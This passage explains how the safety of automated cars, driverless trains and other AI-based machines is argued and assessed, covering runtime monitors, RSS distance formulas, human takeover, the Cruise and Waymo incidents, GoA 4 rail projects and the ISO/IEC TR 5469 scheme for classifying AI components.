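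A monitor can also check perception. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a monitor to check the output of a simulated car's software against a rule they wrote: while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the software must recognise the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, glare, fog or obstacles, the software failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. For example, it raised the alarm when a tracked pedestrian disappeared in the glare of a low sun.

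The rule did not cover the two missed runs, in which the software had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that the software must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. This works in a simulator, which records where the real pedestrians are. A monitor on the road would need another source of that information, and if it had a reliable one, the car could use it to detect pedestrians directly.

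The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6% per run. A shuttle that makes 100 trips a day would still stop needlessly three or four times a day at that rate.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

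The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, explain it as a worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The follower accelerates during its response time and then brakes only as hard as its maker guarantees. With different letters from theirs, the distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c),

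or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its guaranteed braking rate, while u is the speed of the car ahead and c that car's maximum braking rate. The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4 or more. The car ahead can brake at 8. The terms are then 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, so

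d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

The two-second rule taught in driving schools gives almost the same distance, 40 metres. At 30 metres per second, the formula requires 79 metres, while the two-second rule requires only 60.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains machine-checked proofs of the RSS rules for one car following another and for two cars driving towards each other. Such a proof covers every combination of speeds and distances within its model of motion, which no test programme could do. But it applies to a real car only if the numbers in the formula are accurate. The table shows the distance the follower in the example should have kept if one of the assumed values was wrong.

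| What is really the case | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions are correct | 40.4 m |
| The road is wet, so the follower brakes at 3 and the car ahead at up to 6 | 50.4 m |
| The car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second, and the sensors overestimated its speed | 51.3 m |
| The follower needs 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| The car ahead hits a broken-down lorry and stops almost at once | 65.4 m |

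In each of the last four rows, a car that keeps exactly 40.4 metres away follows the rule according to its own calculations but may still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. It is difficult to show that these systems fail independently, as it is with separately written versions of a program. Thick fog, for instance, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

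The last row covers the behaviour of other road users. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the RSS model, compares such exclusions to assuming that no comet will hit the road. Under the model, the automated car is not responsible if another driver cuts in recklessly. This is reasonable for deciding liability in court, but it does not protect the passengers, and reckless cut-ins are more common than comet strikes. A maker who relies on RSS therefore has to show separately how often events outside the model occur and how severe their consequences are.

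Koopman and colleagues also found an omission in the formula. If the follower can brake at a rate of 8 and the car ahead at 4, with everything else unchanged, the formula requires no gap, because the follower would stop well behind the point where the other car stops. But the follower speeds up during its response time while the car ahead slows down, so the two would collide long before either stops. The corrected formula requires a gap of about 1.9 metres. A formula with a proof can therefore still be wrong in cases that its derivation did not consider.

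Using worst-case values everywhere would be safe but impractical, since a distance suited to an icy hill would hold up traffic on a dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the distance continuously, using a braking rate that depends on the road's grip and an extra margin that grows as visibility worsens. Both approaches still depend on detecting conditions correctly, because a car that fails to detect ice will use the formula for a dry road.

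### Handing over to a human

At SAE Level 3, the maker relies on a human to take over when the system reaches a limit, so the safety argument needs evidence of how long people take to do so. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which mostly used driving simulators. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 54 metres in 2.7 seconds and 400 metres in 20 seconds.

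People took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or another device, or doing a task that required them to look away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning was a sound or a vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. This last result is awkward for makers, because users get less practice at taking over as the system improves.

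An average is also the wrong figure for a safety argument. If a Level 3 car allows six seconds for the handover, the assessor needs to know how many drivers take longer than that. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, so a condition that adds a second to the average may add several seconds for the slowest drivers. A fast response may still be a bad one, as when a driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane.

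The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at a phone instead of the road, but attention is a problem even without a phone. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Watching an automated car that rarely makes mistakes is a similar job, with an even rarer signal.

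A human supervisor can also add risk, like the driver who took over on black ice. One remedy in the Bureau of Indian Standards text is a second system that simulates the likely outcome of each decision for the supervisor. On black ice, the display might show the car sliding off the road at the speed the driver wants. This could work for a remote assistant with a minute to decide, but hardly for a driver with three seconds. It would also work only if the system detected the ice.

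A maker can depend less on quick reactions by asking the human only for decisions that can wait. The car has to remain safe in the meantime, which usually means it must be able to stop by itself.

### A pedestrian under a stopped car

For the power press, the minimal risk condition is easy to specify, because a press that has stopped cannot crush anyone's hand. For a vehicle, safety also depends on where, when and how it stops. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites simulation and design studies of this question, including work by Lee and others which found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. A car with a failing sensor might stop in its lane at once, which may cause a rear-end crash. It might instead pull over, which requires it to drive for a few more seconds with poor vision.

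On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

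Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November because the collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was. The engineering firm Exponent investigated and found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a scrape on the side, so the engineers had good reason to choose that fallback, but the car carried it out after a different kind of crash.

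A human driver would very probably have got out to look. The robotaxi had no equivalent check, and it selected its minimal risk manoeuvre using the same perception system that had just misjudged the collision. Staying put after every impact would have prevented the dragging, but on a fast road at night it could leave passengers in the path of a lorry. The maker therefore needs evidence that the car can distinguish such cases, or that its default is the less harmful choice when it cannot. Requiring the car to check for a person underneath before it moves again would be narrower, and engineers can test it.

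### Many cars stopping at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone must stop and take turns. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars also sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm what they had detected, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up. Cars waiting at junctions for an answer added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

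Requests from cars can quickly outpace the assistants who answer them. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, so 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes. The last of them will wait a quarter of an hour for an answer, even though the assistants are working as quickly and carefully as before.

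Waiting for confirmation is cautious for a single car but can be dangerous when many cars do it at once, even though each of the stopped cars may have met its requirements. A fire engine can drive around one stationary robotaxi, but several at the same junction may block it. This danger is easy to miss in a safety case that covers one vehicle at a time, particularly if requests for help are treated as independent events. In a power cut, the requests have a common cause, as do failures in two channels of a machine that run the same faulty program.

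A warehouse with driverless forklifts could also have a power cut, but its operator can stop all the trucks, clear the building and keep people out until the trucks are running again, whereas nobody can clear San Francisco. After the power cut there, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions without working lights, so the maker has to show that the cars handle these junctions well enough without it.

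## Driverless trains on closed and open lines

Like the operator of the driverless warehouse, a metro operator can stop every vehicle and keep people out of the way. A main-line railway can't, although its trains may be just as automated. Railways therefore allow a comparison in which only the environment changes and the level of automation stays fixed at GoA 4, where a train needs no staff on board. GoA 4 is an urban-rail grade, but engineers now apply it to main lines too.

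### How a metro does without obstacle recognition

The first automatic metro opened in the 1980s. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from the French railway SNCF, points out that such metros contain no machine learning and are certified from end to end. However, they need a controlled environment, new infrastructure and new trains. The table lists typical features of such a line.

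| Feature of the line | Hazard that it removes | What the train would otherwise have to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, viaduct or fence | A car, an animal or a trespasser gets onto the track | Anything that might be on the rails |
| Platform screen doors | A passenger falls onto the track or stands too close to the edge | People on the platform |
| Intrusion detection | Somebody gets past the barriers unnoticed | A person on the track |
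| Interlocking | Another train is in the way, or the points are set wrongly | Trains and points ahead |
| Signals sent to the train by cable or radio | The train passes a stop signal | Signals beside the track |
| Position markers in the track | The train stops in the wrong place | Signs and landmarks |

The interlocking is the equipment that sets the points and reserves a stretch of track for one train at a time. It gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated location. The train's computer can calculate when to brake from the train's position, its speed and that location, without sensing the track ahead.

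Some metros use intrusion detection instead of platform doors. Anything that interrupts a beam, whether a child or a newspaper, stops the trains, much as a light curtain stops a power press. Stopping for harmless objects delays passengers, but engineers can test the beam without first listing what might cross it.

### The same grade on an open line

On a main line, cars use level crossings, people take short cuts over the tracks, deer cross where they like, and trees fall in storms. The interlocking still keeps other trains out of the way, and the train can't swerve, so a main line is more closed than a city street. But the driver has had to deal with everything else. At GoA 4, machines must take over these tasks:

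- **Watching the track.** The train must detect a person, a car or a fallen tree, and tell whether it is on its own track or the next one.
- **Reading signals**, wherever the line doesn't transmit them to the train.
- **Locating the train** by signs and landmarks, for instance to stop at the right place in a station.
- **Watching passengers** get on and off where the platform has no screen doors.
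- **Noticing damage.** Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, mention that a driver may hear a rail break.

Monitoring the train's own condition is particularly hard to specify because it depends heavily on drivers' experience, so the three researchers left it out of their assessment.

Watching the track is easier to specify but requires seeing far ahead. A freight train braking at an illustrative 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 120 metres to stop from 40 kilometres per hour and about 1.1 kilometres from 120, and a bend may hide most of that distance. Human drivers also often see a fallen tree too late to stop, so requiring a machine to stop for every obstacle would be unreasonable. Delseny and colleagues expect autonomous trains to be at least as safe as today's trains. To apply that benchmark to obstacle detection, the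 maker would have to know how often drivers notice an obstacle in time, including in near misses that nobody reports.

Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Western Australia run in an environment more open than a metro's but less open than a main line's. Haxthausen and colleagues report that the mining company has run them on a 1,500-kilometre network since 2019, after ten years of work. Nobody can seal off a network that long like a metro tunnel, so an animal or a vehicle may still get onto the track. But few people live nearby, and the trains carry no passengers. If somebody is in front of a train once in ten years instead of once a day, the risk falls by a factor of more than 3,000, even if the train is no better at detecting people. A good record in the desert is therefore weak evidence of safety on a commuter line. For Haxthausen and colleagues, the remaining challenge is to repeat this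 performance on crowded lines through towns and countryside.

### Why the railway standards give no route to approval

In Europe, makers of safety-critical train control systems follow the standards EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129. Haxthausen and colleagues found no guidance in them on how to verify machine learning. According to an analysis they cite, the standards expressly forbid AI components above SIL 1, whereas train protection and interlocking require SIL 4. Lifting the ban would not be enough, because the standards also don't cover the quality of training data or the rules and judgements that used to be the driver's responsibility.

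*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) explains that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a way to make a design fail-safe only against random hardware faults. A neural network that has never learned to recognise a fallen branch has a systematic fault, so duplicating the equipment does not address it. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) notes that EN 50716, a newer software standard, describes the challenges of AI only in abstract terms, in an annex.

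### What ANSI/UL 4600 asks for

Haxthausen and colleagues therefore turned to ANSI/UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for "autonomous products", in the looser sense of "autonomous". Its examples and checklists are about road vehicles, but according to the standard, it can be applied to other systems once the checklists are adapted.

The standard requires a safety case for the whole system. The maker must describe the operational design domain (ODD) and analyse how the system interacts with people, animals and other machines. The maker must also explain how each step, from sensing through perception and planning to control, could contribute to a hazard, and show what reduces the risk. Other sections cover data, software tools, testing, the product's life cycle, and indicators of safety in service.

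According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard also contains long lists of "prompt elements", which remind the maker to consider unusual aspects of the ODD. Such a list can prevent an omission like the one in Tempe, where Uber's designers hadn't planned for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it can't include anything its writers didn't think of.

According to the same paper, assessments under UL 4600 cover the risk of the whole system, and the standard highly recommends adding up the individual risks. Suppose a train has twenty hazards, each with a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each is well below a limit of 10⁻⁷, but together they reach 2 × 10⁻⁷. The maker has to propose the limit, because UL 4600 defines a system as safe if the remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The maker also has to prove that the system meets the limit, and an assessor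 has to examine both the limit and the proof.

### Which trains could be certified

The train controller that Haxthausen and colleagues propose separates AI from decisions about safety. A kernel of conventional software receives the movement authority and controls the brakes. Its designers can specify its behaviour completely in advance, so the existing railway standards cover it. Neural networks may help to detect obstacles, read signals and locate the train, but they only supply information to the kernel. Another component may use AI to save energy, within limits that the kernel enforces. This design resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple component can overrule a complex one.

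In normal operation, the train runs by itself to the end of its movement authority. If its position becomes uncertain, it continues at a lower speed until it passes a marker that confirms where it is. If it loses a vital function, a person drives it remotely or from on board. The train never sets its own destination or extends its own authority, so it is heteronomous in ISO/IEC's sense, even though the researchers call it autonomous.

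With this architecture, they considered freight trains, metro trains and trams certifiable on open lines, but not high-speed trains, because they found reliable obstacle detection only for speeds of up to 120 kilometres per hour. Without good data for higher speeds, the maker lacks evidence for that part of the safety case, even though detection might still work. They considered certification least likely for trains that would negotiate their own routes through the network and keep revising their plans, because nobody can fully specify such behaviour before approval.

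The conclusion about trams is the least convincing. Trams are slow, but on many streets they share the road with cars and pedestrians, which an interlocking cannot keep out. Gleirscher and colleagues mention only metro and freight trains when they summarise the earlier work. The assessment was also a thought experiment, showing how one could structure a safety case provided that the perception modules turn out to be good enough.

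### A hazard rate for obstacle detection

Gleirscher and colleagues tried to quantify that condition for a freight train that detects obstacles with cameras alone. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when something is on it. They set the tolerable rate of this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3. They justify this rate by saying that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. That is true of the people on board, but a freight train that hits a full bus on a level crossing endangers as many people in the bus as a passenger train would.

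Their design has three modules connected to a final voter. Each module has two channels, each with its own camera and computer. One channel runs conventional image-processing software and the other runs a neural network. If either detects an obstacle, the module reports one. The train keeps going only if all three modules agree that the track is clear.

For their example, they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the two channels make their mistakes independently, a module misses

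0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016,

or one obstacle in 625. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that impair its sensors, twice in 24 hours. With a single module, the hazard rate would be

(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

which is more than a thousand times the tolerable rate. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its own inputs but would also be far too high.) With three independent modules, the rate falls to

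(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate.

This result depends heavily on the channels and the modules being independent. The researchers propose testing whether the two channels in a module are independent by recording which pixels each channel relied on and applying a chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two quantities are related. They assume the three modules are independent because each has different software and training.

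Channels that rely on different pixels may still fail together. One might recognise a car by its wheels and another by its windscreen, but both are hard to see at dusk. Suppose that a tenth of all obstacles are difficult, and that each channel misses 31% of these and 1% of the rest. Each channel still misses 4% overall. But even if the channels' misses are otherwise independent, all six now miss the same obstacle about 89 times in a million. The hazard rate is then 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 74 times the tolerable rate.

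At the tolerable rate, all six channels may miss the same obstacle only once in about 830,000 encounters. By the failure-free testing bound, proving this directly at 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss. The researchers' claim that the function is "already certifiable today" therefore seems premature. They also suggest adding radar or laser scanners, which would help at dusk because neither needs daylight.

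Fog could blind all the cameras at once. The researchers expect at least one channel in a module to detect this and trigger an emergency stop. Stopping is safe with respect to collisions, but the design may stop the train often. If each of the six channels raised one false alarm every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

### Searching for a blind spot

A channel may also have a blind spot, a type of obstacle that it never detects. To look for one, Gleirscher and colleagues sort the images for which the neural network reports an obstacle into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one could gradually turn into the other with the network reporting an obstacle throughout. For the conventional software, a class consists of images that take the same path through the program.

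The testers then draw images of obstacles at random from a large database until they have found every class at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect a full set of coupons without being able to choose which one they get next. If class i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

For 100 equally common classes, this gives about 519 draws. To search for a blind spot, the testers add a hypothetical class with a small probability and calculate how many more images they need to find it with high confidence. If none of these images falls outside the known classes, they conclude that the network has no blind spot of that size.

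The rarest class largely determines the number of images. If one obstacle image in a million belongs to the blind spot, the testers need about 3 million images to find it with 95% confidence, the same number as under the failure-free bound. The classes make the search more systematic but don't lower this minimum. The database also has to be representative. If nobody has photographed a hay bale on a railway line, the testers will never sample one, however many images they use.

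### Checking what the train reads

Drivers read signals as well as detect obstacles. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, studied the signals that tell a train in a shunting yard to stop or proceed. They added a runtime monitor that checks whether a reported signal has two similar shapes at the expected angle. The check matters because a train might move if its software wrongly reports a "track free" signal.

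Roßbach and Leuschel tested three versions of a neural signal detector on 28,283 generated images, with and without a monitor. Without the monitor, the versions made between 3,545 and 5,944 false reports. With it, none made more than three. But the monitor also reduced the share of real signals detected, from 52–61% to 47–52%. Missing half of the stop signals is dangerous too, so the monitor solves only the problem of false reports. Roßbach and Leuschel describe full certification under UL 4600 as "currently out of reach", a more cautious judgement than that of Haxthausen and colleagues.

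### What is in service and what is still on trial

Automatic metros and Rio Tinto's ore trains are in regular service. On Europe's open main lines, recent projects have produced designs, tests and partial assessments, but none has reported approval for regular driverless service.

The German project safe.trAIn worked on a driverless regional train from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer, one of the partners. In slides from its final months, safe.trAIn (2025) still listed as problems the lack of a safety standard for AI-based perception on railways and unclear requirements for assessing it. DIN reports that the partners developed the GoA 4 system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. The project also led to specifications for terminology and for the ODD, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

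Zeller and Schnitzer, who work at Siemens, report that the partners wrote an example safety case for selected functions and had it assessed. The argument goes through 22 safety concerns about AI, such as wrong labels in the training data or a lack of robustness. For each relevant concern, the maker sets requirements that somebody can check, then provides evidence that the system meets them. This worked for many of the concerns, but the project couldn't show that it had dealt with four of them:

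- artificial training images may differ too much from real ones,
- the system may be unreliable in unusual situations,
- the system may not recognise how uncertain its own results are,
- conditions on the line may change after the system enters service.

All but the first are closely connected with the open environment. Methods exist for monitoring the last, but the project hadn't applied them to its train. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss a related concern, that the obstacles may change, arguing that humans won't evolve during a train's lifetime. However, what people ride over level crossings may change, as it did when hired electric scooters arrived.

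A second German project, AutomatedTrain, ran from July 2023 to September 2026 and tested the technology on real trains. According to the project's handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a Siemens train at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre prepared itself for service and ran without a driver from its siding to the first platform, at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. A Stuttgart suburban train used the public network, but its object detection worked only in "shadow mode", observing the line without controlling the train. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes the result more broadly, reporting that the project demonstrated the feasibility of GoA 4 on "an open rail network".

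The project's narrow scope is a sensible way to begin. Digitale Schiene Deutschland explains that it covers only journeys without passengers, between the siding and the first or last station. Drivers already make these journeys on sight, at speeds that let them stop for what they see. The independent assessor TÜV Süd examined the system architecture and the requirements, which is a real step towards approval, but a later assessment would still have to establish whether the finished train meets them. SNCF's earlier experiments, which Haxthausen and colleagues mention, were even more cautious, with a driver supervising and a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour.

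A railway line changes little from day to day, and researchers at the University of York propose making better use of this. In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a "milestone" is a cue on a particular route, such as the edge of a platform, that triggers a change in the train's driving state, for example from cruising to approaching a station. Human drivers also learn each route before they drive it in service.

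The York team made 25 simulator runs on a route to Newcastle and used a statistical model to predict the next use of the power or brake control. While the train was cruising, the ordinary model was right 65% to 75% of the time. A version that weighted its inputs according to the driving state reached about 80%, or about 90% when it was also given the previous control inputs. A railway professional had adjusted the weights to get the best results on this route, so the gain may be smaller on others.

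The simulator also gave the model the train's exact position, whereas a real train would have to recognise each milestone. In a small separate check, the team trained a detector on OSDaR23, a public collection of railway images, and tested it on green signals 400 metres away. It detected none of them. At 125 miles per hour, a British driver should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 metres away. The image collection was mainly intended for detecting obstacles and tracks at lower resolution, so better data may well improve the result. The team says it is still an open question how a train outside the simulator can reliably tell that it has passed a milestone.

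## How functional safety standards sort AI components

Haxthausen and colleagues used neural networks to supply their train with information but left the brakes to conventional software. Engineers in other industries face the same choice, and the evidence they need depends on where in the machine they put the AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems published in January 2024, sorts such cases by usage level and technology class. The usage level, from A1 to D, shows how directly an AI component affects a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, shows whether existing methods are enough to develop and check the component.

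### Where the AI is used

The definitions in the table follow the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The examples are added for illustration.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make the system's decisions automatically | A neural network stops a forklift when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions | A model inside a press's protection system reports brake wear |
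| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can then make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the code that decides when the press stops |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no automated decision-making by the function | An AI tool helps to design a warning display |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but able to affect one indirectly | A route planner changes how often a forklift has to stop for people |
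| D | Not part of a safety function and unable to affect one, because it is sufficiently segregated and controlled | A program on a separate computer counts delivered pallets |

These letters do not indicate a level of automation. The network at A1 stops the forklift by itself whether or not a driver is on board, so removing the driver does not change its usage level. The pallet counter may do its whole job without a human and still be at D.

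### Whether known methods are enough

A component is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508. It is in Class II if those standards cover only part of the work but engineers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in Class III if no such methods are known.

A single product can contain elements from different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network belong to Class I because engineers can review them like any other program. The trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

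The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows Class I for machine learning components whose learned parameters people have analysed and verified. Suppose a model uses a straight line with two learned parameters to predict a press's stopping time from the number of strokes since the last brake service. An engineer can check whether the slope is plausible given what is known about brake linings, and test the ends of the range. Nobody can check the millions of parameters in a network that recognises pedestrians this way.

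For Class II, the method starts by dividing the AI system's work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it (which includes training), and processing inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, identify the questions these properties raise, select methods for answering those questions, and set acceptance criteria. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft report, gives robustness and verifiability as examples of properties.

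For the forklift's network, one desired property of the training data might be that it represents everyone the truck will meet, including people in wheelchairs and people partly hidden by a rack. The engineers could count the images of each group, have a second team check the labels, and require a minimum number of images and a maximum share of wrong labels. They would then do similar work for the training process and the finished network's outputs. Finally, they would have to argue that all these criteria together bring the risk down to a tolerable level.

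One of Egawa and Mariani's sample questions is how to determine when verification is complete. In a fenced warehouse with trained staff, engineers may be able to call it complete once they have covered the described conditions. In the public yard, they would have to decide how much searching for undescribed conditions is enough, a question that ISO 21448 also leaves open.

Whether a component belongs in Class II or Class III therefore depends on its use as well as its technology. Because Class II requires methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction", a network could qualify for a function that must prevent nine accidents in ten but not for one that must prevent 9,999 in 10,000. An assessor who reads "Class II" in a maker's documents should ask which safety function, integrity level and environment the classification applies to.

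### What each combination requires

The scheme's main table has six rows and three columns, but most of its entries repeat. It reduces to the following:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | The risk reduction concepts of existing standards apply | Existing concepts, plus an appropriate set of further requirements | No known methods reduce the risk sufficiently |
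| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

At level D the class makes no difference, and even a model that nobody understands is acceptable, because the safety argument concerns the barrier around it. At the other five levels, a Class III component has no route to approval under the scheme, at least with the methods known in January 2024.

The middle column lists "an appropriate set of requirements" for both A1, where the AI may decide whether to brake, and C, where its failure should not be critical. These requirements may differ, but the table gives no way to work out how. The maker must assemble them from existing standards and the report's long review of technical literature, and an assessor must judge whether the selection is good enough. The scheme is much better at identifying the two easy cases, an isolated component and a conventional one,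 than at settling the cases in between.

### Three components and a hydrogen leak

A neural network that triggers a vehicle's emergency braking is at A1. Its trained model is in Class II if the maker can find methods to show the necessary risk reduction, and otherwise in Class III. Good performance so far does not by itself put the model in Class II.

An AI diagnostic aid inside a protection system is at level A2 if it only reports. The brake-wear model could be in Class I because it is simple, while a network that detects unusual noises would probably be in Class II. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the evaluation may change with the role of the diagnosis. A missed warning matters little if maintenance staff inspect the brake every week anyway, but if the firm stops the inspections because it trusts the model, the press's safety depends on the model's reports.

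A route optimiser that is isolated from all safety functions is at level D. Isolation can be hard to establish because software can affect a safety function without exchanging data with it. Suppose a forklift's conventional stopping function fails once in 10,000 demands, and people step into the truck's path twice a day. The truck will fail to stop about once in 14 years. If the optimiser then finds a shorter route past the canteen, where people step into the truck's path 20 times a day, the truck will fail to stop about once in 16 months. The stopping function is as reliable as before and the optimiser runs on a separate computer, but the risk is ten times as high because the stopping function is needed ten times as often. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives an AI technique that changes this demand rate as its example of level C. The optimiser is at level D only if something limits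 its routes so that they cannot raise the demand rate appreciably.

The same problem arises in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026), which proposes an AI system for use while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed room on board, the system estimates the leak rate from the first sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see a map of expected concentrations with confidence bounds. A separate emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, automatically closes the valves when the hydrogen concentration reaches the lower flammability limit of 4% in air.

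Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI system as level D because it is independent of the shutdown. It may use the same sensors, but a wrong forecast cannot keep the valves open. However, the forecast is meant to lower the demand rate by letting operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, and a forecast that wrongly reassured them could raise it. By the report's own example, this looks more like level C. Level D is defensible if "no impact on the safety function" is read narrowly, since the shutdown works the same way whatever the AI predicts.

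Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the system on hydrogen releases in an open-ended channel because they had no open data from the relevant room on a ship. If the system is classified D, the lack of ship data need not delay approval, because the shutdown protects the ship by itself. If it is classified C, an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence from a ship before the operators rely on the forecasts.

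### Moving a component to another cell

Designers can often change a component's classification more easily than they can improve the evidence for it. If the maker of the forklift cannot show that its pedestrian network is reliable enough for A1, it can add a laser scanner with conventional software that stops the truck for any object in its path. The network then serves only to slow the truck earlier and more smoothly. If the scanner alone brings the risk down to a tolerable level, the network provides additional risk reduction and its failure is no longer critical, so it moves to C.

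The condition about the scanner is much easier to meet in a warehouse than on a road. Indoors, the truck can stop for every object, since few of them are harmless and delays matter little. A car that braked hard for every plastic bag would cause rear-end crashes, so its conventional channel would have to tell bags from children, which is the task that led its maker to use a neural network. The maker also has to classify the network separately for each hazard. A network that can only add braking may be at C for the hazard of hitting pedestrians, but it creates another hazard if it can brake hard on a motorway for no reason.

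Changing the technology moves a component along the other axis. Replacing the noise-detecting network with the straight-line model would move the diagnostic aid from Class II to Class I, but the aid might then miss some faults that wear does not explain.

A component can also move to a more demanding level without any change to its software. Suppose the warehouse operator notices that the route optimiser now keeps trucks away from the canteen at lunchtime, so the operator removes the barrier there. The safety argument then relies on the optimiser to keep trucks away from people. The optimiser is now at A1 because it is part of a safety function and decides automatically. Its maker may never hear of this, so the operator needs a rule that nobody removes a protective measure without checking what will protect people in its place.

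### Learning in operation

Footnotes to the scheme's table allow components at levels A1 to C to learn only offline, during development. Only components at level D may continue to learn in operation. Another passage in the Bureau of Indian Standards text is slightly less strict, advising only that designers consider learning systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

A network that goes on learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The effects of new training data are also hard to separate. Extra images of wheelchairs may make the network better at recognising wheelchair users but worse at recognising people on ladders. In conventional software, engineers usually design protective measures not to interfere with each other, and can test each one separately.

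A component's environment can change even if the component is forbidden to learn. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, for instance when a warehouse replaces its lamps and every camera image looks different. In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes. For example, a model may have learned how close a worker can safely stand to a machine. If the firm later speeds up the machine, a distance that used to be safe no longer is, although the sensor readings look the same as in training.

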